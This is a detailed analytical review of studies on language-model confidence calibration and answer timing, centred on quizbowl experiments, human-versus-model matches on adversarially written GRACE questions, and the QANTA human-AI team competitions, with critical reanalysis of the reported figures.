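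Igoe and colleagues tested two much stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, on biological evidence. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug makes a particular gene less active in a line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis.

As results accumulated, both models assigned more probability to the truth. They also ranked hypotheses fairly well. If one supported and one unsupported hypothesis were picked at random, each model would give the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better, within the margin of error, than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. Their probabilities were too low overall, and individual results changed them too much.

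Igoe and colleagues measured overreaction by comparing changes in the models' stated odds with changes in how often hypotheses turned out to be supported. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large. An untrained open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too large. Both frontier models also had slopes below 1. Training the open model with a proper scoring rule raised its slope to 0.89.

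This kind of overreaction would hurt the performance of a quizbowl buzzer with a fixed threshold, because a single exaggerated jump in confidence can trigger a buzz.

Some evidence is relevant but doesn't yet make a question answerable. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, used questions that require a chain of three facts, such as where the spouse of a film's director was born. Given the first two supporting paragraphs, an untrained model was 71 percent confident that it could answer, but it succeeded only 6 percent of the time. Every version with evidence contained three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones added where necessary, so the model was not simply responding to the amount of text.

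They asked each model whether it had enough information to answer correctly, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about ruling out other answers. They trained each model to make its confidence match its own success rate, which they measured by having it answer ten times from the same evidence. On the incomplete chains, confidence fell from 71 to 16 percent.

They also checked whether changes in confidence followed changes in the success rate. For Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, training raised the correlation between the two from 0.43 to 0.63 on the questions with chains of facts. This kind of measure suits quizbowl better than tau because it doesn't penalize a model for losing confidence after a clue that makes it more likely to answer wrongly.

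Larger models may become confident more slowly. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a small Qwen model was more than 70 percent confident after the first piece of evidence in 46 percent of runs on one image benchmark, compared with 13 percent for a newer and much larger model. The small model's final confidence was higher for wrong answers (93 percent) than for right ones (89 percent). The prompt mentioned a 90 percent threshold, and the model may simply have reported numbers near it.

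But stronger models can also commit too easily. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 frontier models on outcomes they could not have known. The models committed to an answer in 6.5 percent of cases without any evidence and in 54 percent when they saw a full panel of data. When the panel described something else, the rate fell to 3.5 percent, so the models were responding to the data's relevance and not just to a longer prompt. But they overestimated how much they could infer from relevant data.

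How often models committed to an answer varied widely by model and subject. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5 percent of cases about cryptocurrencies but 86 percent of those in three other fields, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 46 percent to none. A threshold that works for one model or subject may therefore fail badly for another.

### Whether confidence drives the choice to answer

Even when researchers can extract a model's confidence, that confidence may not affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They turned 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options, and recorded the probability a model gave to its chosen option. In a second round, they added a fifth option for declining to answer.

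OpenAI's GPT-4o couldn't decline questions in the first round and got 63.7 percent right. In the second, it could decline, and did so on 56.6 percent of the questions. It got 69.1 percent of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence made declining about 12 percentage points less likely. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily Wikipedia could supply relevant information.

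GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 percent. That threshold would maximize expected points if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as many points as a right one earned. But the instructions included warnings that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so 77 percent is not a fixed property of the model.

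To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal state of another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that the model answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly preferred its answer to declining, and on the other 25 the preference was weak. The researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity on the second group from its average on the first. This gave them a direction that they could add to the model's activity, or subtract from it, while it answered 500 other questions.

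Gemma declined to answer 66.5 percent of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent under the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, so the intervention changed how often the model answered much more than how accurate its answers were.

A statistical analysis attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2 percent to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This division is less convincing than the overall effect. The confidence measure included the probability of the option to decline, and the model declines when that option is the most probable, so part of the 67.1 percent may describe the decision itself. The direction also came from questions that differed in how strongly the model preferred answering to declining, so adding it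 may have made the model less inclined to decline without making it more sure of its answer.

The first-round confidence avoids this problem because the model could not decline to answer in that round, but it shows only a correlation. Together, the two results make it likely that something close to confidence affects whether the model chooses to answer.

In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80 percent, it declined half the time even at a threshold of about 46 percent. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions and needed different wording. The researchers had also excluded a Llama model that declined only 4 percent of questions, so the findings apply to models that were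 already willing to decline.

The four remaining models also stated their confidence in words. Their stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after accounting for those probabilities. Researchers may therefore need both measures to predict when a model will buzz, but may do better with token probabilities alone if they want to improve its buzzes.

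The models in this study had no further evidence to wait for, so the experiment doesn't show whether models consider the value of waiting. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It let four models look at safety evidence, at some cost, before deciding whether to deploy a system. Claude Opus 4.8 looked nearly every time, while OpenAI's o3 skipped the evidence most often.

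The models often cited the probability of a problem as a reason for their choice, but changing that probability had little effect. This doesn't contradict Kumaran and colleagues, because the probability concerned an outside risk, not the model's confidence in an answer. The way the prompt described the evidence could change a close decision, but the models seldom mentioned it. A model's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it chose to wait.

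## Live matches between language models and human teams

The studies so far compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, its choices or an exact probability. Sung and colleagues compared models with people in live quizbowl matches on the GRACE questions. A match records only the guesses players choose to give, so they also ran a survey in which players wrote down a guess after every clue.

### Questions written to mislead a model

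Sung and colleagues hired six writers and ten editors through a quizbowl forum. As a writer drafted a question, the software showed the guess that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made after each sentence, its confidence, and whether it would buzz. Writers had to keep GPT-3.5 from guessing correctly before the second-to-last sentence. The researchers also encouraged them to write clues that drew confident wrong guesses.

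The answer to one question was the number three. A draft included the clue that this number of characters appears in the name of a Chinese classic, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The finished question instead describes the *Three Character Classic* as a children's teaching text that opens with the idea that people are born good. Someone who knows the book can still answer, but the wording no longer hints at its title.

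The questions were also hard for newer models. The table compares accuracy on GRACE and TrickMe, an older set of quiz questions designed to mislead computers.

| Share of clues revealed | GPT-4 on TrickMe | GPT-4 on GRACE | GPT-4o on GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.1% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| 60% | 82.2% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 40.4% | 42.9% |
| 100% | 93.7% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

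On GRACE, both models stayed below 50 percent until they had at least 90 percent of the clues.

This way of writing questions limits what the results can show. GPT-3.5 is an earlier model from the company that made GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so clues that led it to confident errors were likely to lead those models to some too. Nobody rewrote clues until a human team was confidently wrong, and the editors removed anything that might confuse people. GRACE can therefore show that models have a weakness skilled writers can exploit, but not how often that weakness would matter on ordinary questions.

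### How the matches worked

Seventeen human teams played 93 matches, 55 against a model and 38 against each other, in three competitions in the United States. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. The players averaged 5.5 years of experience, and the best teams at each site won prizes of up to $150.

The researchers worked out the models' buzzes in advance. They gave each model the question in steps of about 13 words, with similar old questions and answers as examples, and recorded its guess and confidence at each step. The model's buzz point was the first step at which its confidence passed a fixed threshold. When the moderator reached that point in a match, a buzz sounded and the human team heard the model's guess.

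A model had one buzz point and one answer for each question, whichever team it played, so repeating the question against another team produced new information only about the people. The model also couldn't react to the match, for example by waiting for the giveaway after its opponents had interrupted with a wrong answer.

### Correct and wrong buzzes

GPT-4 and GPT-4o made substantially more wrong buzzes per match than the human teams, and GPT-4's were especially frequent early in the question. GPT-4 also made fewer correct buzzes than half of the human teams for most of the question. Mistral did far worse than the other models and the human teams. The top quarter of human teams made more than twice as many correct buzzes per match as the best model.

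That last comparison is biased in favor of the human teams, because the researchers ranked them by their total correct buzzes. The top quarter would have had a high count even if luck played a large part in the ranking. The count also depends on knowledge, since a team that knows more answers has more chances to buzz correctly.

Sung and colleagues argue that the models' main problem was calibration. In the survey, the lower three quarters of players guessed correctly less often than GPT-4 and GPT-4o for most of the question. In the matches, the lower three quarters of teams usually had a better balance of correct and wrong buzzes than the models. This suggests that people can know less than a model and still make better decisions about when to buzz. But the researchers ranked the surveyed players and the competing teams separately, so the two groups may have contained different people. A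 team can also draw on all its members' knowledge, so it knows more than a typical player answering alone.

In every subject, GPT-4 had a lower ratio of correct to wrong buzzes than people, while GPT-4o had a slightly higher one. GPT-4o's result is harder to explain, because a model that buzzes correctly less often than people and wrongly more often can't have a higher ratio. The paper doesn't resolve this conflict, so its evidence of poor buzzing is stronger for GPT-4 than for GPT-4o.

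### Separating timing from knowledge

A match shows how often a player's buzzes are right. To judge timing, it is more useful to know how often the player buzzes when their guess is right and how often when it is wrong. Some invented counts, with 100 guesses in each row, illustrate the difference.

| Player | Buzzes on right guesses | Buzzes on wrong guesses | Share of buzzes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
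| Person, hard questions | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 80% |
| Model, hard questions | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 57% |
| Model, easier questions | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 89% |

On the hard questions, the person and the model know the same amount, since each has 40 right guesses, but the person is better at choosing which guesses to give. On the easier questions, 89 percent of the model's buzzes are right, higher than the person's 80 percent, because the model has more right guesses to give. It is no better at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones than it was on the hard questions.

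The two rates also help distinguish a badly set threshold from uninformative confidence. Lowering the threshold makes a model buzz on more of both its right and wrong guesses. A player who buzzes more often when right and less often when wrong than another must therefore have a better sense of which guesses are right.

Psychologists make the same comparison when they study metacognition, the ability to recognise whether one's own thinking has succeeded. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review measures based on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies one such measure to language models:

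$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

For a quiz player, $H$ would be the probability of buzzing when right and $F$ the probability of buzzing when wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. On the hard questions, $d'$ is about 1.5 for the person and 0.6 for the model.

If the bell curves are a fair description, no threshold would let the model match the person, who buzzed on 60 percent of right guesses and 10 percent of wrong ones. A threshold that limited the model to buzzing on 10 percent of its wrong guesses would let it buzz on only 24 percent of its right ones. To buzz on 60 percent of its right guesses, it would also have to buzz on 37 percent of its wrong ones.

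A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more informative confidence. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small open models on factual questions shown in full. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher token-based confidence 76 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. Google's Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four, but its confidence was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. On another set of questions, Cacioli found no relationship between the models' accuracy and how informative their confidence was.

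The share of right guesses that a player buzzes on still depends on knowledge as well as timing, because some right guesses are lucky. For example, a model might pick *The Magic Flute* from five equally likely operas. A player who often guesses like this should buzz on a smaller share of their right guesses than a player who knows the subject well.

### The survey of fifteen players

The fifteen players in the survey each answered 35 to 40 GRACE questions, marking after every clue whether they would buzz. One player called the task "remarkably hard". The researchers split the players into a stronger and a weaker half and averaged the buzzing rates within each half.

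For most of the question, both halves of the human teams were more than 50 percent likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models stayed below 45 percent. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz when their guess was wrong, and GPT-4 was the most likely of the models to buzz on a wrong guess. One sentence in the paper describes the models' figure as the chance that a buzz is right, which would make the comparison meaningless, but the rest of the analysis treats it as the chance of buzzing on a right guess.

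People seem to have been better than the models at recognising when they were right, since they usually made fewer wrong buzzes. The survey's scoring rewarded early answers, which could have made people bolder than the models, whose thresholds had a different purpose. But boldness alone would have led to more wrong buzzes as well as more right ones.

However, each half of the survey contained only seven or eight people, so one unusual player could noticeably change an average. One participant's wrong buzzes did rise sharply near the end of the question.

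Sung and colleagues also found that people became more likely to buzz on a right guess as they received more clues, while the models became less likely to do so. They suggest that more clues strengthened people's confidence but not the models'.

The way they counted buzzes offers another explanation. They included guesses only up to a player's first buzz, and seem to have treated the models the same way. Suppose a model guesses correctly on ten questions after the first clue, with 98 percent confidence on five and 80 percent on the others. With a threshold of 97 percent, it buzzes on the first five, so only the other five count at the next clue. Even if its confidence on them rises to 90 percent, it buzzes on none. Its chance of buzzing when right has fallen from 50 percent to zero, although its confidence has not fallen on any question.

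People's early buzzes also remove questions from the count, but people don't have to keep the same threshold throughout. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. On GRACE, the confidence of all four of their models tended to rise during a question by all five measures (Kendall's tau 0.40 to 0.73). This makes it less likely that models generally fail to gain confidence from clues, though the results don't directly contradict the survey, because the models were different and the measure included wrong guesses.

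### Scores for stated and token-based confidence

The researchers also scored six models on their confidence at every clue, without using a threshold. The table gives CalScore, which weights early clues more heavily, and the ordinary Brier score. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | CalScore, stated | CalScore, token-based | Brier score, stated | Brier score, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
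| GPT-4 | 0.588 | 0.684 | 0.274 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4o | 0.604 | 0.661 | 0.266 | 0.341 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.373 | 0.323 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.803 | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.843 | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.302 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.716 | 0.553 |

Sung's (2025) dissertation, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text*, also describes the study but gives GPT-4o's token-based CalScore as 0.654. This differs slightly from the study's figure and doesn't change GPT-4o's rank.

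The Brier scores are poor. GPT-4's accuracy averaged about 31 percent over the five stages in the earlier table. If it had reported 31 percent confidence in every guess, its Brier score would have been about 0.21, better than either of its actual scores.

Llama 3.1 8B's ranking differs most between CalScore and the Brier score. It has the best Brier score for token-based confidence but ranks fourth on CalScore, where only confident, correct guesses get the best scores.

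GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored better on stated confidence than on token-based confidence, but their buzzes in the matches depended on token probabilities. The models might have buzzed better if the researchers had used their stated confidence instead.

### Clues that misled the models

The models were best calibrated on questions that included names closely tied to the answer, even obscure names. They did well on a question about telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes) that mentioned the protein TRF2, and on one about Brooklyn that mentioned the neighbourhood of Midwood. They did worse when a clue described something without naming it, as in a question that described pieces by the composer Maurice Ravel instead of giving their titles.

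They also struggled when several answers seemed plausible. One question asked about fish as a Buddhist symbol. Other animals also have symbolic meanings in Buddhism, so a player who recognizes only the general subject should have low confidence in any guess.

Names of people or things other than the answer could mislead the models. A question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, an author from the town. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker". The models were also poorly calibrated on a question about Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which mentioned Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault long before it named Descartes.

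Some errors were much stranger, such as when the correct answer was Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* and models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". No human gave an answer so far from the correct one. Models also gave a song title when the question asked for a surname, made up schools of philosophy, and sometimes buzzed before any useful clue had appeared. In a later tournament, described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teammates muted an AI player for the rest of the game because of a blunder it made.

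The players noticed a difference between what the models knew and how they used it. One wrote that the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it. People had their best ratio of correct to wrong buzzes in literature, which was the worst or second-worst subject for every model. All the models did relatively well in science. GPT-4o's CalScore for stated confidence was 0.54 in science and 0.67 in literature, according to the first version of the paper by Sung and colleagues.

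### How much the threshold explains

A model buzzed only when the probability of its whole answer exceeded a threshold that the researchers, not the model, had chosen. The matches therefore tested each model together with its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using questions from a 2023 exhibition in which expert players competed against ChatGPT. The threshold was about 97 percent for the GPT models and about 95 percent for Mistral.

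Token probabilities can be very high for wrong answers, so even a threshold of 97 percent may not prevent wrong buzzes. The 2023 questions were not written to draw confident errors, so a guess above the threshold was more likely to be right on them than on GRACE. The invented model in the earlier table has the same problem. With the same buzzing rates, 89 percent of its buzzes were right on the easier questions and 57 percent on the hard ones. A researcher who had seen only the results on the easier questions might have considered its threshold safe.

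The researchers chose the thresholds using expected wins, which also leave out the penalty for wrong buzzes. A higher threshold, chosen with that penalty included and on questions like those in GRACE, would probably have prevented some of the models' early errors.

A higher threshold would have stopped some correct buzzes as well as wrong ones, and the models already buzzed on fewer of their right guesses than people did. Changing the threshold alone could not have made the models match people on both right and wrong guesses.

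A better measure of confidence might have helped more. The procedure used the probability of the whole answer, which favoured short answers. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 99 percent, has a total probability of about 96 percent and doesn't trigger a buzz, while a one-token answer with a probability of 98 percent does. GRACE answers typically have three or four words, so this rule may have stopped the models from buzzing on some well-supported right guesses. Their apparent lack of confidence in right answers may partly be an effect of answer length.

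The matches are therefore good evidence that these models, with these buzzers, timed their answers worse than strong human teams, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the information needed to buzz well.

### Newer models

These results come from models that are several generations old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the GPT-4o version from August 2024. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested on GRACE in 2026 also date from 2024, and their average accuracy over the whole question ranged from 27 to 48 percent. *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (2026), which includes results for the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is an unrelated benchmark with the same name. It tests whether models can find unsupported steps in reasoning.

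There appear to be no published results for current models on the quiz questions. Current models would probably answer more of them correctly, partly because the writers were trying to mislead GPT-3.5. The questions have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. Higher accuracy alone would not show better timing. To measure timing, researchers would need to compare how often the models buzz when their guess is right and when it is wrong, preferably on new questions and with thresholds set on questions of similar difficulty.

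## Buzzing agents in the 2025 and 2026 QANTA competitions

Researchers set the buzzing thresholds for the models in the GRACE matches, but entrants in the 2025 and 2026 QANTA competitions built the AI players and chose their own rules for when to buzz. The AI players also joined human teams instead of opposing them, so a wrong buzz from an AI player prevented its own teammates from answering the question.

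### Mixed teams in 2025

*AI, Take the Wheel* analyses two tournaments from June 2025, one in person and one online. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games of 20 tossups each. Before each round, the teams took turns picking two AI players, with the lowest-scoring team picking first. Each AI player, or agent, was a program that called one or more language models. The human players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they had to judge the agents by their play.

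The study counts 16 agents, but its appendix describes eight for tossups and eight for bonuses, which the organisers combined in pairs, so there may have been only eight different rules for buzzing. After each word, a tossup agent received the question so far and returned a guess and a decision to buzz or wait. One agent got its answer from a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another compared answers from different models and set its confidence to zero unless they agreed. A third made four calls and used some of them to adjust its confidence for how complete the question seemed.

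The writers used the GRACE method to draft questions meant to mislead models, and each set had a theme, such as music or spatial reasoning. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a tossup on the composer Clara Schumann, with clues about rhythms and themes from several of her works. People often waited for more clues, while agents confidently answered "Franz Liszt" or "Frederic Chopin".

Across both tournaments, agents were wrong on 29.4 percent of their buzzes and people on 20.0 percent of theirs. People answered 17.9 percent of the questions before any agent had buzzed. The agents' higher error rate probably doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. According to Carroll, on a recent set of questions from the same research group, the AI system answered 70 percent correctly and people about 55 percent.

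The size of the gap is uncertain because the study recorded only 387 tossup responses. If half of them came from agents, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the buzzes were on the same questions.

Teams tended to mute agents that were doing badly, which kept some wrong buzzes out of the record and made the agents' error rates look better. But some human buzzes were also easier, because when an agent interrupted with a wrong answer, the people on the other team could wait for the giveaway without risk.

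### Why a team would mute its own agent

One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90 percent confidence, but the answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. A team could mute an agent before the game or between questions. A muted agent couldn't buzz for the rest of that game, but it still suggested answers to bonus questions.

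The average agent's buzz was worth making if we count only the points it earned. With 70.6 percent of buzzes right, and 5 points off for each wrong one, a buzz earned

$$0.706\times10-0.294\times5\approx5.6$$

points on average. But it also used up the team's only attempt. If a human teammate had buzzed instead, with the people's error rate of 20 percent, the average would have been 7 points. A team should therefore mute an average agent only if its own people would otherwise have buzzed on at least 80 percent of the questions the agent took. Few teams are likely to be that quick, so muting makes most sense for agents that are worse than average or are playing on a subject they handle badly.

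Teams seem to have followed this reasoning. The researchers found that an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted agents up to 30 percent more on themes that were difficult for them, including music and spatial reasoning, and tended to let them play on literature and military history.

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more tossup points per game than they would have without muting. Those eight achieved 79 percent of the gain that perfect muting would have brought. The ninth, a strong human team, muted its agents too readily and lost points the agents would have won.

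### How the researchers estimated the possible gain

For each of the 20 opportunities to mute the agent in a game, the researchers estimated how the team's tossup points would have changed if it had muted the agent or left it active. They then found the choices that would have earned the most points with advance knowledge of every question and later buzz. They call these choices the oracle policy, and the possible gain is the number of points a team would have added by following it.

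The estimate is most reliable when an agent would have buzzed early with the right answer, since the researchers could check its guess. It is less reliable when an agent interrupted with a wrong answer, because that locked its teammates out and nobody knows what they would have done. Without the wrong buzz, the team would have been 5 points better off if its human players had stayed silent, 15 if one of them had answered correctly, and no better off if one of them had also interrupted with a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that they lack this information, but count the removal of an early wrong buzz as a net benefit.

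They also left out bonuses, which makes muting look better than it was. Suppose a muted agent would have buzzed on ten more questions, seven times wrongly and three times correctly, and its teammates wouldn't have answered any of them. Muting avoids losing 35 tossup points and gives up 30, for a gain of 5. But each correct tossup also earns a bonus, which was worth about 24 points at the rate teams answered bonus questions. Muting the agent would therefore have lowered the team's score by about 68 points overall. The result would be more favourable to muting if teammates could have answered some of the ten questions.

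Of the roughly 150 muting decisions, only 9 percent came at the best time under the oracle policy, while 73 percent came later and 18 percent came earlier. This is compatible with the teams' 79 percent of the possible gain, because a mute can miss the best time without reducing the gain. If an agent buzzes on the fifth question and not again until the twelfth, muting it after the fifth has the same effect as muting it after the eleventh. The paper doesn't explain which of these would count as the best time.

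Late muting isn't necessarily poor judgement either. The oracle policy can mute an agent just before its first mistake, but a team has to learn from mistakes. Suppose half of the agents are right on 80 percent of their buzzes and the other half on 40 percent. An agent that gets its first buzz wrong has a 75 percent chance of being one of the weaker ones, but only a 60 percent chance if it had one correct buzz before the mistake. Since a mute lasted for the rest of the game, a team could reasonably wait for more evidence, as a player does when deciding whether to buzz.

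Early mutes came 9.8 questions too soon on average, and the researchers conclude that teams sometimes gave up on an agent after a few errors. They also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit their other figures. Only 18 percent of mutes were early, so they could make the average mute no more than about 1.8 questions early, and late mutes would have reduced that figure.

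The agents' stated confidence was little help in deciding when to trust them. On bonus questions, players gave their own answer and then saw the answers and confidences of their two agents. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered "carbon" with 93 percent confidence and the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87 percent. Teams that used stated confidence to choose an answer were right 52.3 percent of the time, which the researchers describe as barely better than chance. Teams relied on confidence in only 2.2 percent of the decisions in which they revised a guess with AI help, so this result comes from few cases. They may also have used it mainly when they had no better guide.

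### Images, costs and new rules in 2026

In 2026, QANTA added photographs, artworks, maps and scientific diagrams to the clues, and scheduled tournaments for 27 and 28 June. QANTA's *Human Rules* (2026) also gave teams more ways to control their agents. A team could let an agent buzz freely, mute it, or have a person buzz on its behalf. The team chose before the game and could switch once, at half-time. It could also mute an agent between questions and unmute it at half-time.

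When a person buzzes for an agent, the agent acts as the guesser and the person as the buzzer. The rules let people see the agent's confidence during the question but forbid teammates from discussing the answer. Comparing people's buzzes for an agent with that agent's own buzzes could show whether people use its confidence better than its built-in rule does.

The organisers also took the cost of running a system into account, in two ways. On QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks agents against recorded human buzzes, the cheaper agent takes precedence when two buzz at the same word. For the competition's prizes, QANTA's *Computer Rules* (2026) reduce a system's points according to its size. A system of size $S$ that earns $V$ points in a class with a maximum size of $C$ receives

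$$V'=V\left(1-\frac{S}{C}\right)$$

In the class for systems under 500 megabytes, a 250-megabyte system keeps half of its points and a 50-megabyte system keeps 90 percent, so the larger system must earn at least 1.8 times as many points to win.

The prize rules also score early answers differently from how the leaderboard does. A correct answer earns 10 points, plus 3, 2 or 1 if it comes in the first, second or third quarter of the question. Answering correctly at the first opportunity earns another 2 points. The rules list no deduction for a wrong answer, but they include plans for a separate leaderboard column that rewards systems for holding back when uncertain.

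Suppose a system is 25 percent sure of its guess at the first opportunity and expects to be 35 percent sure at the end. Under the prize rules, it would average 3.75 points by answering immediately and 3.5 by waiting, so it should answer. Under the leaderboard rules, a wrong buzz loses half as much as a right one earns, so answering early would lose points on average and the system should wait. An entrant who tuned a buzzer for one set of rules could do badly under the other.

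### A buzzer with a 90 percent threshold

Das and Provath entered the leaderboard with a tossup agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. At each step, the model stated a guess and the probability that it was right, and the agent buzzed when that probability reached 0.90.

This threshold is far above the break-even confidence of one third. A high threshold can still make sense because stated confidence is often inflated and the next clue may be worth waiting for. Das and Provath describe their rule as maximizing expected value, but their formula leaves out the value of waiting.

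They also found that the model became overconfident when a science question mentioned an isolated number or measurement, so they added an instruction that they call the Numeric Firewall. It required the model to keep its confidence low unless the number came with a named person or thing, an explicit formula, or several independent clues that agreed. In other early errors, the model confused closely related answers, such as Frodo with Bilbo and Nick Carraway with Jay Gatsby.

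On the leaderboard, the agent buzzed on 94.2 percent of questions and was right on 72.5 percent of those buzzes. Its expected score was 0.238 points per question. The model reached the threshold in almost every question, so the threshold mainly affected when the agent answered and rarely whether it answered.

If every buzz met the threshold, the model's average stated confidence when it buzzed was at least 90 percent, which is at least 17.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Das and Provath also mention "position-aware thresholding" during development, so the final threshold may have varied within a question, which could make the gap smaller. They also report a "tossup accuracy" of 78.4 percent without defining it. Even if that were the share of correct buzzes, average confidence would still have been at least 11.6 points too high.

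The gap can arise even if the model isn't overconfident throughout the question, because a buzzer acts on the first high confidence it receives. Suppose that on seven questions out of ten, the model reaches 90 percent confidence in a right guess and stays there for ten steps. On the other three, it reaches 90 percent confidence in a wrong guess and stays there for two steps before its guess changes. Its guesses at that confidence are right in 70 of 76 steps, or 92 percent, so it appears well calibrated. But a buzzer that answers at the first such step is right on only seven questions out of ten. To set a threshold, a researcher needs to know how often the model's guess is right when its confidence first crosses that threshold.

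Buzzing was still worthwhile despite the agent's overconfidence. With 72.5 percent of its buzzes right, the agent would have averaged about 0.55 points per question if it had faced no opponent. Its actual score was lower because a buzz counts only if it comes before the recorded human's buzz. The two scores can't reliably be used to infer how often the agent buzzed first, because the published scores may have been rescaled. In one row of the leaderboard, the headline score is exactly half of another score that isn't explained.

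### The evidence for the threshold

Das and Provath chose 0.90 after trying three thresholds on a small set of practice tossups.

| Result | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzes that were right | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Average buzz position (tokens) | 25 | 39 | 48 |
| Average score per question | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Das and Provath don't give the number of questions, but each percentage is a multiple of 25, so each could come from as few as four buzzes. An agent that is right on 72.5 percent of its buzzes would get four out of four about 28 percent of the time, so the perfect result at 0.90 is compatible with the much lower accuracy on the leaderboard. They conclude that the trends "largely transferred" to the competition, but they tested only one threshold there, so they have no trend to compare.

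The results for the 0.85 and 0.90 thresholds are also hard to reconcile. If the guesses and confidences were the same in both, lowering the threshold could make the agent buzz earlier but never later. The most it could lose on a question is 1.5 points, when a correct buzz worth 1 point becomes a wrong one worth −0.5. Since a quarter of the buzzes at 0.85 were wrong, the average score could have fallen by at most 0.375, from 0.5 to about 0.13. The reported score of 0.0 at 0.85 suggests that the model's answers changed between runs, the questions differed, or one of the figures is wrong.

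Higher thresholds probably prevented some bad buzzes, as expected with an overconfident model. But the experiment was too small to show that 0.90 was better than 0.85, and it didn't test thresholds above 0.90. Confidence was so inflated on the leaderboard that 0.95 might have worked better, though it might also have made the agent too slow.

Das and Provath's other explanations for their result have even less support. They say that the Numeric Firewall significantly reduced wrong buzzes on science questions and that simple prompts consistently beat elaborate ones, but they give no figures for either claim. Their score shows that the whole system did well against other entries, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. They could have tested the firewall by running the same agent on the same questions with and without it.

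### The missing final standings

Das and Provath report the highest tossup and overall scores at the time of their evaluation. The surviving copy of the leaderboard supports only the claim about the overall score, where their 0.402 is ahead of 0.377 and 0.370. On tossups, an entry called Sid_Tossup_Agent scored 0.246, slightly above their 0.238. Its overall score is also 0.246 because its builder didn't enter an agent for bonuses. Das and Provath name the 0.370 entry as their closest rival, so the 0.377 entry probably appeared after they wrote their paper.

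The two tossup scores differ by less than one point per hundred questions. In Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's simulation, reliably telling two systems apart took thousands of questions, so this difference is weak evidence that either agent was better at timing its buzzes.

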